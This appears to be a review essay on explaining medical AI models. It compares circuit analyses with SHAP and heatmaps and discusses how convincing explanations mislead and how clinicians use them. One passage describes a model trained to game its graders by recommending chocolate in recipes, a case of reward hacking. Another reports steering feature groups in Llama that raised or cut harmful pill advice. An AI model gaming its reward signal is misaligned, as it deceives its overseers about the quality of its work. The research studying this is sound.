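Circuit researchers can also use importance methods to work out what an internal feature means. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* treats the feature's activity as the output to explain, and uses integrated gradients and AttnLRP to find the image patches that drive it. These patches often differ from the ones where the feature is most active, because attention mixes information from the whole image. A researcher who labelled the feature from its most active patches alone could easily mislabel it.

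This overlap makes any comparison between the two kinds of explanation hard to interpret. If a circuit method beat a heatmap, the reason might be a better scoring technique, better units, or the connections between units, and only the connections are specific to circuits.

### Models whose mechanism is known

The cleanest test would use a model whose steps are known in advance. The two main sources of such models are Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, and InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits. Researchers have mostly used these models to compare circuit methods with one another, as Miller and colleagues did when they retested ACDC.

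The small transformer that outputs the proportion of "x" characters shows how a circuit might be compared with importance scores. Given "xaxa", it outputs 2/4 = 0.5. Relative to a baseline with no "x", SHAP and integrated gradients would give each "x" a score of 0.25. These scores correctly predict that replacing one "x" with an "a" lowers the output to 0.25. A correct circuit, in which an attention head averages over all the characters so far, predicts the same result, so this change can't distinguish between the two explanations.

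Adding another "a" at the end lowers the output to 2/5 = 0.4. The circuit predicts this, but the list of scores has no entry for a fifth character. Which explanation does better therefore depends partly on which changes the researcher tests. For a fair comparison, the researcher would choose those changes beforehand and include some that users of the model are likely to care about.

The MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues does not make this comparison either, since it ranks circuit methods against one another. The methods that were best at finding circuits either estimate each part's effect, as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients does, or learn which parts to keep. So some of the best circuit methods use techniques from the feature-importance methods that circuits are supposed to improve on.

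The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find where a model holds an intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. They copy the candidate features from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as the addition algorithm predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which researchers train to find one particular value.

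This counts against the idea that sparse-autoencoder features are better units for locating a mechanism, but it doesn't make circuits less faithful than heatmaps. Autoencoders still have one practical advantage, because a researcher can use them before she knows what value to look for. With distributed alignment search, she would have to suspect that a model was computing "preeclampsia" before she could find it.

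### SHAP scores for internal features

If importance methods work on internal parts, SHAP might identify the features that matter without a long series of interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 small. They ran sentences from film reviews through the model and used a sparse autoencoder to represent its layer 7 activity with 32,768 possible features. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from those features whether a review was positive. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input each scored the features by their contribution to the probe's output.

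To check the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed zeroed or strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. Their most informative comparison used a small neural network with 116 features as the probe, because the three methods are mathematically identical on a linear probe.

The three methods' scores agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but much less with the effects of strengthening each feature. The correlation with the size of the effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and a statistically non-significant 0.20 for gradient × input. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random sets of 20 features, none of the correlations was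 statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

SHAP scores for individual sentences were not much better than scores averaged over many sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the effect of removing each feature, compared with 0.37 for the averages. The individual scores did better on the direction of the effect, with a correlation of 0.09 compared with −0.44, but mainly because the averages tended to get the direction wrong. A doctor would learn little about an individual patient from either kind of score.

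However, the SHAP scores measured how much each feature mattered to the probe, while the interventions measured its effect on GPT-2. A feature might help the probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose its next word, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. Their results are good evidence that a probe's importance scores can't replace interventions on the language model, but weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the system it is applied to.

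The researchers also edited sentences in ways that had a known effect on sentiment. When they added an opinion clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature changed by the edit above a random other feature about 79% of the time. When they instead deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, SHAP did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out. This could matter in medicine, where the absence of a finding from a patient's notes is sometimes the important clue.

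The experiment supports the part of the case for circuits that is about interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed didn't score the words of the review or trace connections between features, so they didn't compare circuits with ordinary importance charts.

### Following influence through the written reasoning

VTRACE counts both an input's direct influence on a model's answer and its influence through the words the model writes before answering. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that does this for the sentences of a prompt.

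CAGE builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, either from the prompt or written by the model, and uses an ordinary importance method to get the edges. For each piece the model wrote, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune their graphs of internal features.

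Suppose 30% of the influence on a model's answer comes directly from the patient's age and 70% from a diagnosis the model wrote earlier. Her age accounts for 20% of the influence on that diagnosis, and her blood pressure for 80%. A method that counts only direct influence would credit only her age. CAGE also counts influence through the diagnosis, so it gives age 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and blood pressure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

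Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the direct versions of five importance methods, including integrated gradients, using deletion tests that removed whole sentences of the prompt. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one that asks the model to repeat facts from its prompt, with an average improvement of 11%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic word problems, with an average improvement of 16%.

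The 80 results are not independent, because each set of 40 reuses the same models and problems with two closely related measures. Some margins were also tiny. In one comparison, the area under the deletion curve fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. Several others were large, such as the drop from 0.285 to 0.221 for Llama 3 8B on the arithmetic problems, with a method that replaces one sentence at a time.

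Walker and Ewetz also added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and checked whether each explanation spread its credit roughly evenly over the original ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases. This test is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it assumes that the model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need. If the model ignored one of those sentences and guessed correctly, a faithful explanation would score poorly.

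The name "attribution graph" is confusing here, because CAGE's graph contains no internal features. Walker and Ewetz say their method does not directly interpret the model's internal computation. CAGE's success supports the claim that an explanation is more faithful when it includes intermediate steps, at least when the model has written those steps down. It doesn't show that the hidden steps in an Anthropic graph would bring a similar improvement. CAGE also discards negative influence, so it could not show that a specialist's note had ruled out a diagnosis.

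### Heatmaps corrected with internal features

In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, a TU Wien thesis, Šula (2026) used internal features to improve a heatmap. Šula started with TransMM, which combines a model's attention weights with gradients to score each patch of an image. Šula then used sparse autoencoders to find the internal features active in each patch, multiplied each feature's strength by its gradient, and added up the results for each patch. Patches with high totals got more weight in the heatmap, and those with low totals got less.

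The tests covered chest X-rays, pictures from inside the digestive tract and photographs from ImageNet. In one test, Šula replaced 20 random patches with an average value, recorded the change in the model's score for its answer and compared it with the total importance of those patches. The correlation between the two measures faithfulness. As a control, Šula repeated the test after shuffling the table that links each internal feature to a direction in the model's activity.

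| Images | Plain heatmap | Corrected heatmap | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Digestive tract | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The corrected heatmaps also scored better than the plain ones on two other measures for all three kinds of image, although one of the improvements for the digestive tract was not statistically significant. Šula tuned the correction to do well on these same measures, which gives the corrected heatmaps some advantage, but used separate images for the final test.

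This is perhaps the closest of these studies to a direct comparison, because both heatmaps explain the same model and are tested the same way. It shows that information from inside a model can improve an importance map. Šula goes further, concluding that the improvement depends on the concepts the features represent, because the shuffled features did much worse.

The mathematics gives some reason for doubt. The supplement to a later workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), shows what happens when the feature scores for a patch are added up. If *g* is the gradient, *x* the model's real activity at that patch, *x̂* the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and *ε* the reconstruction error, the total is

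*g* · *x̂* = *g* · *x* − *g* · *ε*

Here *g* · *x* is an ordinary gradient score that needs no autoencoder. The individual features drop out of the total, which differs from the ordinary score only because of the autoencoder's error. Shuffling multiplies each feature's strength by some other feature's gradient, so it ruins the total as well as the link to concepts. The shuffled control's poor results therefore don't show that recognisable concepts caused the improvement. The ordinary gradient score would be a better control, but the thesis's final tests compare the corrected heatmap only with the plain and shuffled ones.

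The individual features are still useful for seeing why a heatmap changed. In a photograph of an academic gown, for example, a feature that detects faces reduced the weight on the wearer's face. But the correction sometimes made the heatmap less faithful. In some pictures of giant pandas, a feature for fur reduced the weight on the panda's own coat.

Another feature responded to text and watermarks, and Šula suggests that reducing its weight probably stops the model from using them as a shortcut. But the correction changes only the heatmap. If an X-ray classifier relied on a hospital's label, the label should stay visible in the explanation so a radiologist could notice the problem.

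### Medical coding

Metzger, Patil and colleagues argue in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) that sparse autoencoders give doctors more insight than SHAP or LIME. They cite a medical-coding study in which, they say, autoencoders gave better-grounded explanations than attention. Their description fits *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), but the results of that experiment are more mixed.

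Medical coding means translating a patient's notes into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, which hospitals use for billing and records. Many systems explain their codes with label attention, which scores each word separately for each code. Wu and colleagues give an example where label attention highlights the word "and" for a wound infection after surgery. Using an autoencoder, they found a feature for wounds that fail to heal in the model's activity at that word, so the highlight may not be the mistake it appears to be. The model had presumably stored information from the surrounding text there.

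To see whether this was common, Wu and colleagues examined other highlighted words of little meaning, such as conjunctions. In 91% of cases, at least one of the word's strongly active features had the expected code among the ten codes it affected most. The figure was 61% for plain neurons, so autoencoder features clearly did better than neurons here, unlike in Mueller's benchmark. The test is fairly lenient, though, since random features passed it in 37% of cases.

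They also compared explanations by removing parts of the model's activity and measuring the effect on its codes. A good explanation should identify something that affects the code being explained and little else, so they divided the fall in the top code's probability by the total change in the probabilities of all the other codes.

| What they removed | Fall in the top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
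|---|---|---|---|
| The highlighted words | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Internal features of the highlighted words | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Internal features of all words | 0.878 | 183.530 | 0.005 |

Adding internal features to label attention raised the ratio only from 0.316 to 0.326. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, reached 0.318 when used the same way. Without attention to select the words, the features did far worse, at 0.005 for this autoencoder and 0.061 for another type. This suggests that most of the precision came from the importance scores, although the comparison is not entirely fair, because removing features from every word in a long note is a much more drastic change.

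The study therefore supports using both kinds of information together, with attention showing where to look and internal features suggesting why a word mattered. It is weak evidence against importance scores in general, because label attention is only one such method. Wu and colleagues did not test SHAP because it would be too slow for notes with thousands of tokens. They also examined only the model's last layer, so they did not trace a circuit.

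The internal features were also less coherent than the attention scores. Wu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the two highest-scoring words were for each code or feature. The average similarity was 0.42 for label attention and 0.31 for the better autoencoder. In a separate test, a physician and a medical trainee saw five words at a time, four of which activated the same feature, and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 49% of the time for one autoencoder and 56% for the other, compared with 44% for random features.

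## How can a convincing circuit story be false?

A circuit story can be false even if every measurement behind it is correct. An attribution graph starts as thousands of numbers. Researchers make it readable by naming internal features, grouping them and discarding most of the graph, and they also choose which cases to publish. They can go wrong at each step. Readers who know the subject can add mistakes by filling gaps in the story with their own reasoning.

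### A question that fits two diagnoses

Lindsey and colleagues describe a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue and mild shortness of breath, whose ankles swell by evening. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one symptom to ask him about, it answered "chest pain". The graph contained features for heart failure, for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack) and for heart symptoms in general. All of them made "chest" a more likely answer.

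A doctor would probably read this as a differential diagnosis in which the model suspected heart failure, considered acute coronary syndrome as a more dangerous alternative, and picked the question about severe chest pain because it best separates the two, such pain being more typical of acute coronary syndrome.

Lindsey and colleagues agree that the question is excellent for that purpose, but they could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses in this way, or whether the immediate danger of acute coronary syndrome had affected its choice. The man's swollen ankles and shortness of breath fed into the heart failure features, as a doctor would expect, but the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of his symptoms.

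A simpler explanation also fits the graph. Texts about either condition often mention chest pain, so each group of features might make "chest" more likely without the model comparing the two conditions. In an invented example, chest pain occurs in 80% of patients with acute coronary syndrome and 30% of those with heart failure, while another symptom occurs in 70% of both. A model that adds up associations would generate a question about the other symptom, since 70 + 70 is more than 80 + 30, while a model that compares the diagnoses would generate one about chest pain, since the other symptom is equally common in both. To find out which explanation is true, researchers would need a prompt for which the two predict different questions.

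After giving its answer, the model wrote that chest pain would point to a more acute and possibly life-threatening condition. This sounds like the doctor's version, but an explanation written after the answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

### Naming internal features

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018, could appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports that, in the 2021 study, the concept a neuron seemed to encode in one dataset was unrelated to the one it seemed to encode in another. A researcher who looked only at hospital notes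 might give a neuron a medical name that made no sense for news articles.

Circuit researchers now mostly study learned internal features instead of neurons, but they still name these features from examples. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels "very rough interpretations". When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one of the features labeled "Texas" in the graph represented Texan law and government, which has little to do with the question.

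*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) used the same question with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. But on five related sentences, it also responded to "the" and "as", and it was most active on "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that the feature helps the model output "capital".

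The strongest examples also encourage researchers to look for a feature's cause in the nearby text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether nearby text explains the activity of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. For a neuron in a later layer, the cause could be several paragraphs back in a long set of patient notes.

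### Grouping and pruning

Researchers can unintentionally build their conclusion into a group of features. The preeclampsia group, for example, combines features for the word itself with features for the condition's symptoms. If some of the symptom features respond to visual disturbances, part of the group already represents the answer. Suppressing the group could then change the answer even if the model had never used a diagnosis. Researchers could check this by suppressing the name features and the symptom features separately.

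Grouping neurons can also hide their effects. Arora and colleagues often found neurons that responded to the same words but pushed the answer in opposite directions. If researchers put such neurons in one group, their effects may cancel out and the group may seem unimportant. With three standard clustering algorithms, between 10% and 23% of the neuron pairs within groups had opposite effects on every output. The algorithm by Arora and colleagues reduced this to 0.1% or less.

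Two very different groupings of features can pass the same test. For the Dallas question, a person had sorted 21 features into five groups, while Birardi and Paulo's program sorted 458 into eight. Birardi and Paulo used each grouping to try to make Gemma answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the 49 other states. The person's grouping succeeded for 38 states and the program's for 40, so the test gives little reason to prefer either one.

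Pruning can leave a story in which each step is real but the whole is misleading. Lindsey and colleagues found the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but also direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features. A diagram without these connections would suggest that the answer depended entirely on the Texas step. The researchers report that several routes were active at once for almost every prompt they studied.

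An intervention may not reveal what a circuit explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model deliberately trained to have odd habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes to raise its scores from the systems that graded its answers. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it said "Chocolate". The features related to raising those scores contributed only weakly to this answer, less than several other routes did. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who saw only that experiment could easily have mistaken a minor route for the main one.

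### Choosing which cases to publish

Lindsey and colleagues report success on about a quarter of prompts, but say this rate is hard to measure precisely. They also say that the examples they highlight are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The figure counts the graphs that the researchers found informative, whether or not they had shown them to be correct. A false story that makes sense may well be more satisfying than a true one made up of many small influences. The follow-up experiments catch some false stories, but the researchers tried to run these experiments only after they had picked out the interesting cases. Their medical section presents the preeclampsia case and three others. A doctor who read it could reasonably expect a similar diagram for her own next question, but she probably wouldn't get one.

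### When an intervention opens a new route

Experiments inside the model are the main defence against these errors, but they can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a single direction in a model's activity, instead of whole components, can change the output by activating a route other than the one the researcher thinks she is testing.

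Here is an invented network that shows how. It has one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1, and three neurons:

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *C* = 0, output = *A* + 2*C*

The output always equals *X*, and the information always travels through *A*. Nothing downstream uses *B*, and *C* does not change with *X*. A researcher might patch the direction that weights *B* and *C* equally, copying its value from a run with *X* = 1 into a run with *X* = 0. The average of *B* and *C* is 0.5 in the first run and 0 in the second, so the patch raises both neurons by 0.5. The output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, as if *X* had been 1. The researcher would conclude that she had found the route from input to output, but the network never uses that route.

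The risk of a false story is greatest when researchers search many directions for one that gives the result they expect. *The Dead Salmons* also cites 2025 work in which a related family of causal methods produced explanations of networks with random weights.

### Networks with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. A network with random weights is the AI equivalent of the dead salmon, because it has learned nothing that a method could explain.

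In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that seemed interpretable. Birardi and Paulo add that automatic scores for label quality could be similar for random and trained transformers. One likely reason is that even random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so text about pregnancy produces different activity from text about cars. A label may therefore fit a feature well without describing anything the model learned.

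The obvious safeguard is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. With *B* copies, *The Dead Salmons* calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tried this with probes on BERT. At every layer, the probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers stood out. The layers that did not stand out may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words, but the probes' success is poor evidence that those layers computed it.

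The paper demonstrates the control only for probes and calls it a low bar. A circuit that passed it could still have the wrong labels or leave out an important route.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

The best-known circuit story is probably about poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They concluded that the model had planned the rhyme, because changing these features affected the rhyme only when they made the change at the line break.

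Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the parts of this story separately on four much smaller open models, in seven combinations of model and transcoder. In every combination the intervention worked at only one position, as in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and changes at the line break had no effect.

Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, so a single effective position is not in itself a sign of planning. The size of the effect was more informative. In the two combinations where the intervention could change the generated text, it raised the probability of the chosen word to 0.48 and 0.85, while random features never raised the probability of their own favoured words above 0.003. The effect disappeared in Gemma with random weights.

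Jacopin also intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one test, the inserted word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme didn't change. Jacopin thinks these results limit where the planning story applies but don't refute it, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the features were found by a different method. That seems right, but someone who knew only that intervening worked at a single position could have told the planning story about these models too, with little support.

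*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, sets two conditions for calling something a plan. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" and already has an Austin feature active at "Texas". This feature could meet the first condition, but it probably fails the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between activity that lets a probe read the coming rhyme and activity that researchers can replace to redirect the rhyme.

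For "Someone who handles financial records is", the larger Qwen-3 models met both conditions. They had features for "accountant" that made them write "an" instead of "a". Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Strengthening them helped models that had failed, while strengthening random features did not. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the accountant features promote "an" directly. This could not explain the whole result, because freezing all the other features made the effects much weaker.

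On rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely chose the earlier words to fit it. The conditions were therefore strict enough to rule out an explanation the researchers had reason to expect.

Lindsey and colleagues use a weaker version of this safeguard, because they fixed their labels in advance but did not formally register their hypotheses. Fixing the labels does not stop researchers from choosing which results to publish, though they do report failures. For instance, they expected features for unfamiliar names to make the model decline questions, but activating those features was not enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan.

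### Testing labels by steering

Arora and colleagues' program, ADAG, automates the grouping and naming of neurons. It groups neurons by which words activate them and which outputs they affect. One language model then writes a label for each group, and another uses the label to predict the group's behaviour. A higher correlation between predicted and measured behaviour means a better label.

On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the program's labels predicted which words activated a group about as well as an expert's labels did (0.77 compared with 0.78), and they predicted the group's effects on the output better (0.81 compared with 0.65). The program had an advantage because it could choose the best of 20 labels, but the result is still a reason not to treat human labels as the standard.

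A harder test is whether a group does what its label suggests. Arora and colleagues used a prompt in which a rushed user has five leftover pills. Llama sometimes responds by recommending taking all five at once. They switched off several groups or doubled their activity, and had another model judge 50 answers in each condition. With the groups unchanged, 28% of the answers were judged harmful.

| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
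|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group made harmful advice much more common, as its label suggests. Two other groups had effects that seem opposite to their labels. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. Yet when Arora and colleagues compared different wordings of the prompt, both groups had correlated with harmful advice in the direction their labels suggest. An engineer who relied on the labels and correlations could have made the model more dangerous by removing the "unsafe" group.

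Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, uses fixed rules to name features from their activity on a few related sentences. To test the names, they suppress the features named for one thing, strengthen those named for another and check whether the model's answer changes to match. This worked for 72.8% of pairs of US states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. It worked for only 18.9% of pairs of painters' first names, compared with 1.1% for random features. They tried several strengths and combinations of feature groups for each pair and kept the best result, but did the same for the random features. All the tests used one small model and questions that need two steps of factual recall.

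In three of the four subjects tested, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. Losing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. The preeclampsia experiment provides somewhat better evidence, because the new answer was a symptom of a rival diagnosis. Researchers could run a more convincing test by swapping in the features for a third diagnosis and checking whether the model's answer became one of its symptoms.

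### Is a false circuit more persuasive than a false heatmap?

A false circuit diagram may be more convincing than a false heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found, by scrambling a network, that a false heatmap can look convincing, but a doctor still has to work out why the highlighted region mattered. A circuit diagram gives her the reasons in medical language. Lindsey and colleagues write that the preeclampsia graph "mirrors clinical diagnostic thinking". This resemblance shows only that the explanation is plausible, but a doctor may take it as a sign that the graph is correct.

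A more detailed circuit story has more opportunities for error. If a story has five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole story has only a 59% chance. A reader who finds each step believable may therefore be too confident in the whole story.

On the other hand, a detailed story is easier to refute. Jacopin could test the planning story because it specified a position and a set of features, whereas a heatmap contains fewer claims that an experiment could contradict. That detail helps researchers more than doctors, who usually can't run experiments on a model and would have to rely on someone else's.

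The experiments described here tested models rather than readers, so they don't show which kind of false explanation people believe more readily. To measure that, researchers would have to give people true and false explanations of both kinds and count how many false ones they accept.

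## Can clinicians understand and use either kind of explanation?

Clinicians can usually make some sense of importance scores and heatmaps, but there is little evidence that these help them catch a model's mistakes. In the most informative trial, heatmaps did not clearly keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. Researchers know even less about how clinicians would use internal features or circuits. In one small test, medical experts could predict when well-labelled internal features would be active, but predicting this is much easier than following a circuit.

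### What clinicians want to know

A doctor who asks why a model gave an answer may want to check that answer for one patient, for example to see whether a drug allergy affected it. She may want a warning that the model has made a mistake, or medical reasons that she can compare with her own and repeat to a colleague. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and be useless for the others.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals discussed three kinds of explanation for a risk score: SHAP charts, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that gives a simple rule sufficient for the prediction. Eight interviewees wanted to combine several kinds. Most thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often enough on its own, but they wanted counterfactuals when a prediction seemed uncertain. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and letting the doctor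 click through to the counterfactuals.

This arrangement is sensible because a counterfactual directly shows how a prediction would respond if one measurement changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores don't show this reliably.

*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* describes a system for patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The paper concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough unless someone also explains them in words.

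Clinicians who understand the scores may still find them hard to believe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several participants objected that the variables in a feature-importance explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor in this position can't tell from the list whether it accurately describes a model that relies on something irrelevant, inaccurately describes a sensible model, or reflects a real medical pattern she doesn't know about.

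Most research on how clinicians use explanations is about feature-importance scores. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical software. More than 80% of the studies used methods such as SHAP and GradCAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but they often took more mental effort to use and often did not match how clinicians reason.

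Gambetti and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, still see little systematic evidence of how explanations affect real clinical decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, and they also say the role of explanations in clinical decisions is poorly understood.

### Do heatmaps point to the right place?

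A heatmap could help a radiologist see whether a model is using the diseased part of an X-ray or something irrelevant. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested how well seven heatmap methods locate ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts' outlines match.

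Saporta and colleagues measured the overlap between two outlines by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. They also checked, less strictly, whether the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average it was 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on the single-pixel test.

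The averages hide large differences between findings. GradCAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and one without, the model would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. Yet the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. A radiologist who judged the model by its heatmap would have badly underestimated its accuracy.

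The heatmaps may still have been faithful despite these results, because the model may have been using a finding's surroundings, like the road beneath the car in Petsiuk's example. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method was at fault. Their main comparison also covers only X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding, so it doesn't test whether a heatmap would look suspicious when the model was wrong. GradCAM located findings better when the model was more confident, but doctors probably need the most help with uncertain cases.

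Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, asked seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, to assess heatmaps from their model. The model detects a group of rare muscle diseases on MRI scans and was about 95% accurate. The radiologists examined five heatmaps, chosen to include both good and poor examples. A few comments were positive, but most described the maps as having little diagnostic use, and none of the radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

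The radiologists seem to have had good reason to ignore the heatmaps. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also ran a deletion test, gradually blurring each scan starting from either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring areas. On average, the order made almost no difference to the model's prediction. However, a bad heatmap is weak evidence that a prediction is wrong. Nobody in the study saw the predictions without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the radiologists' distrust the heatmaps caused.

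Agreement with an expert's outline is also an unreliable standard because the experts disagreed with one another. The heatmaps matched a senior radiologist's outlines better than five of the seven radiologists did on one measure of agreement, but worse than all seven on another.

### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

Clinicians in other studies have liked the explanations much better. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model's predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper describes this survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation. A useful explanation should lead clinicians to trust the model less when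 it is wrong, and such ratings can't show whether these reports would do that.

The trust clinicians report may not predict what they do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared explained AI advice with the Centor score, a familiar checklist for diagnosing strep throat. Participants reported less trust in some versions of the AI advice than in the checklist but were more likely to agree with the AI.

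Researchers can avoid relying on stated trust by measuring how far the advice changes a clinician's judgement. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 20%, the model estimates it at 60%, and she then changes her estimate to 40%. The weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, so she has moved halfway towards the model's estimate. The formula doesn't include the patient's real risk. If that was about 20%, moving towards the model's estimate made hers worse.

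In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), clinicians saw a model's results alone, with SHAP, and with a clinical explanation, in an order that varied between participants. They accepted the model's advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system more usable.

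The result shows that clinicians respond to reasons in medical language. It doesn't show that they made better decisions, because greater acceptance helps only when the advice is good. In the prescribing study, by contrast, adding a feature-importance explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's suggestion, possibly because the suggestion alone had already persuaded most of those who were open to persuasion.

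### Do explanations improve diagnoses?

Some studies do find that explanations improve decisions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI advice came with a visual annotation on the X-ray. Those who were not specialists in the task benefited most. But all the advice in this experiment was correct, so anything that made the physicians follow it more closely would have improved their accuracy.

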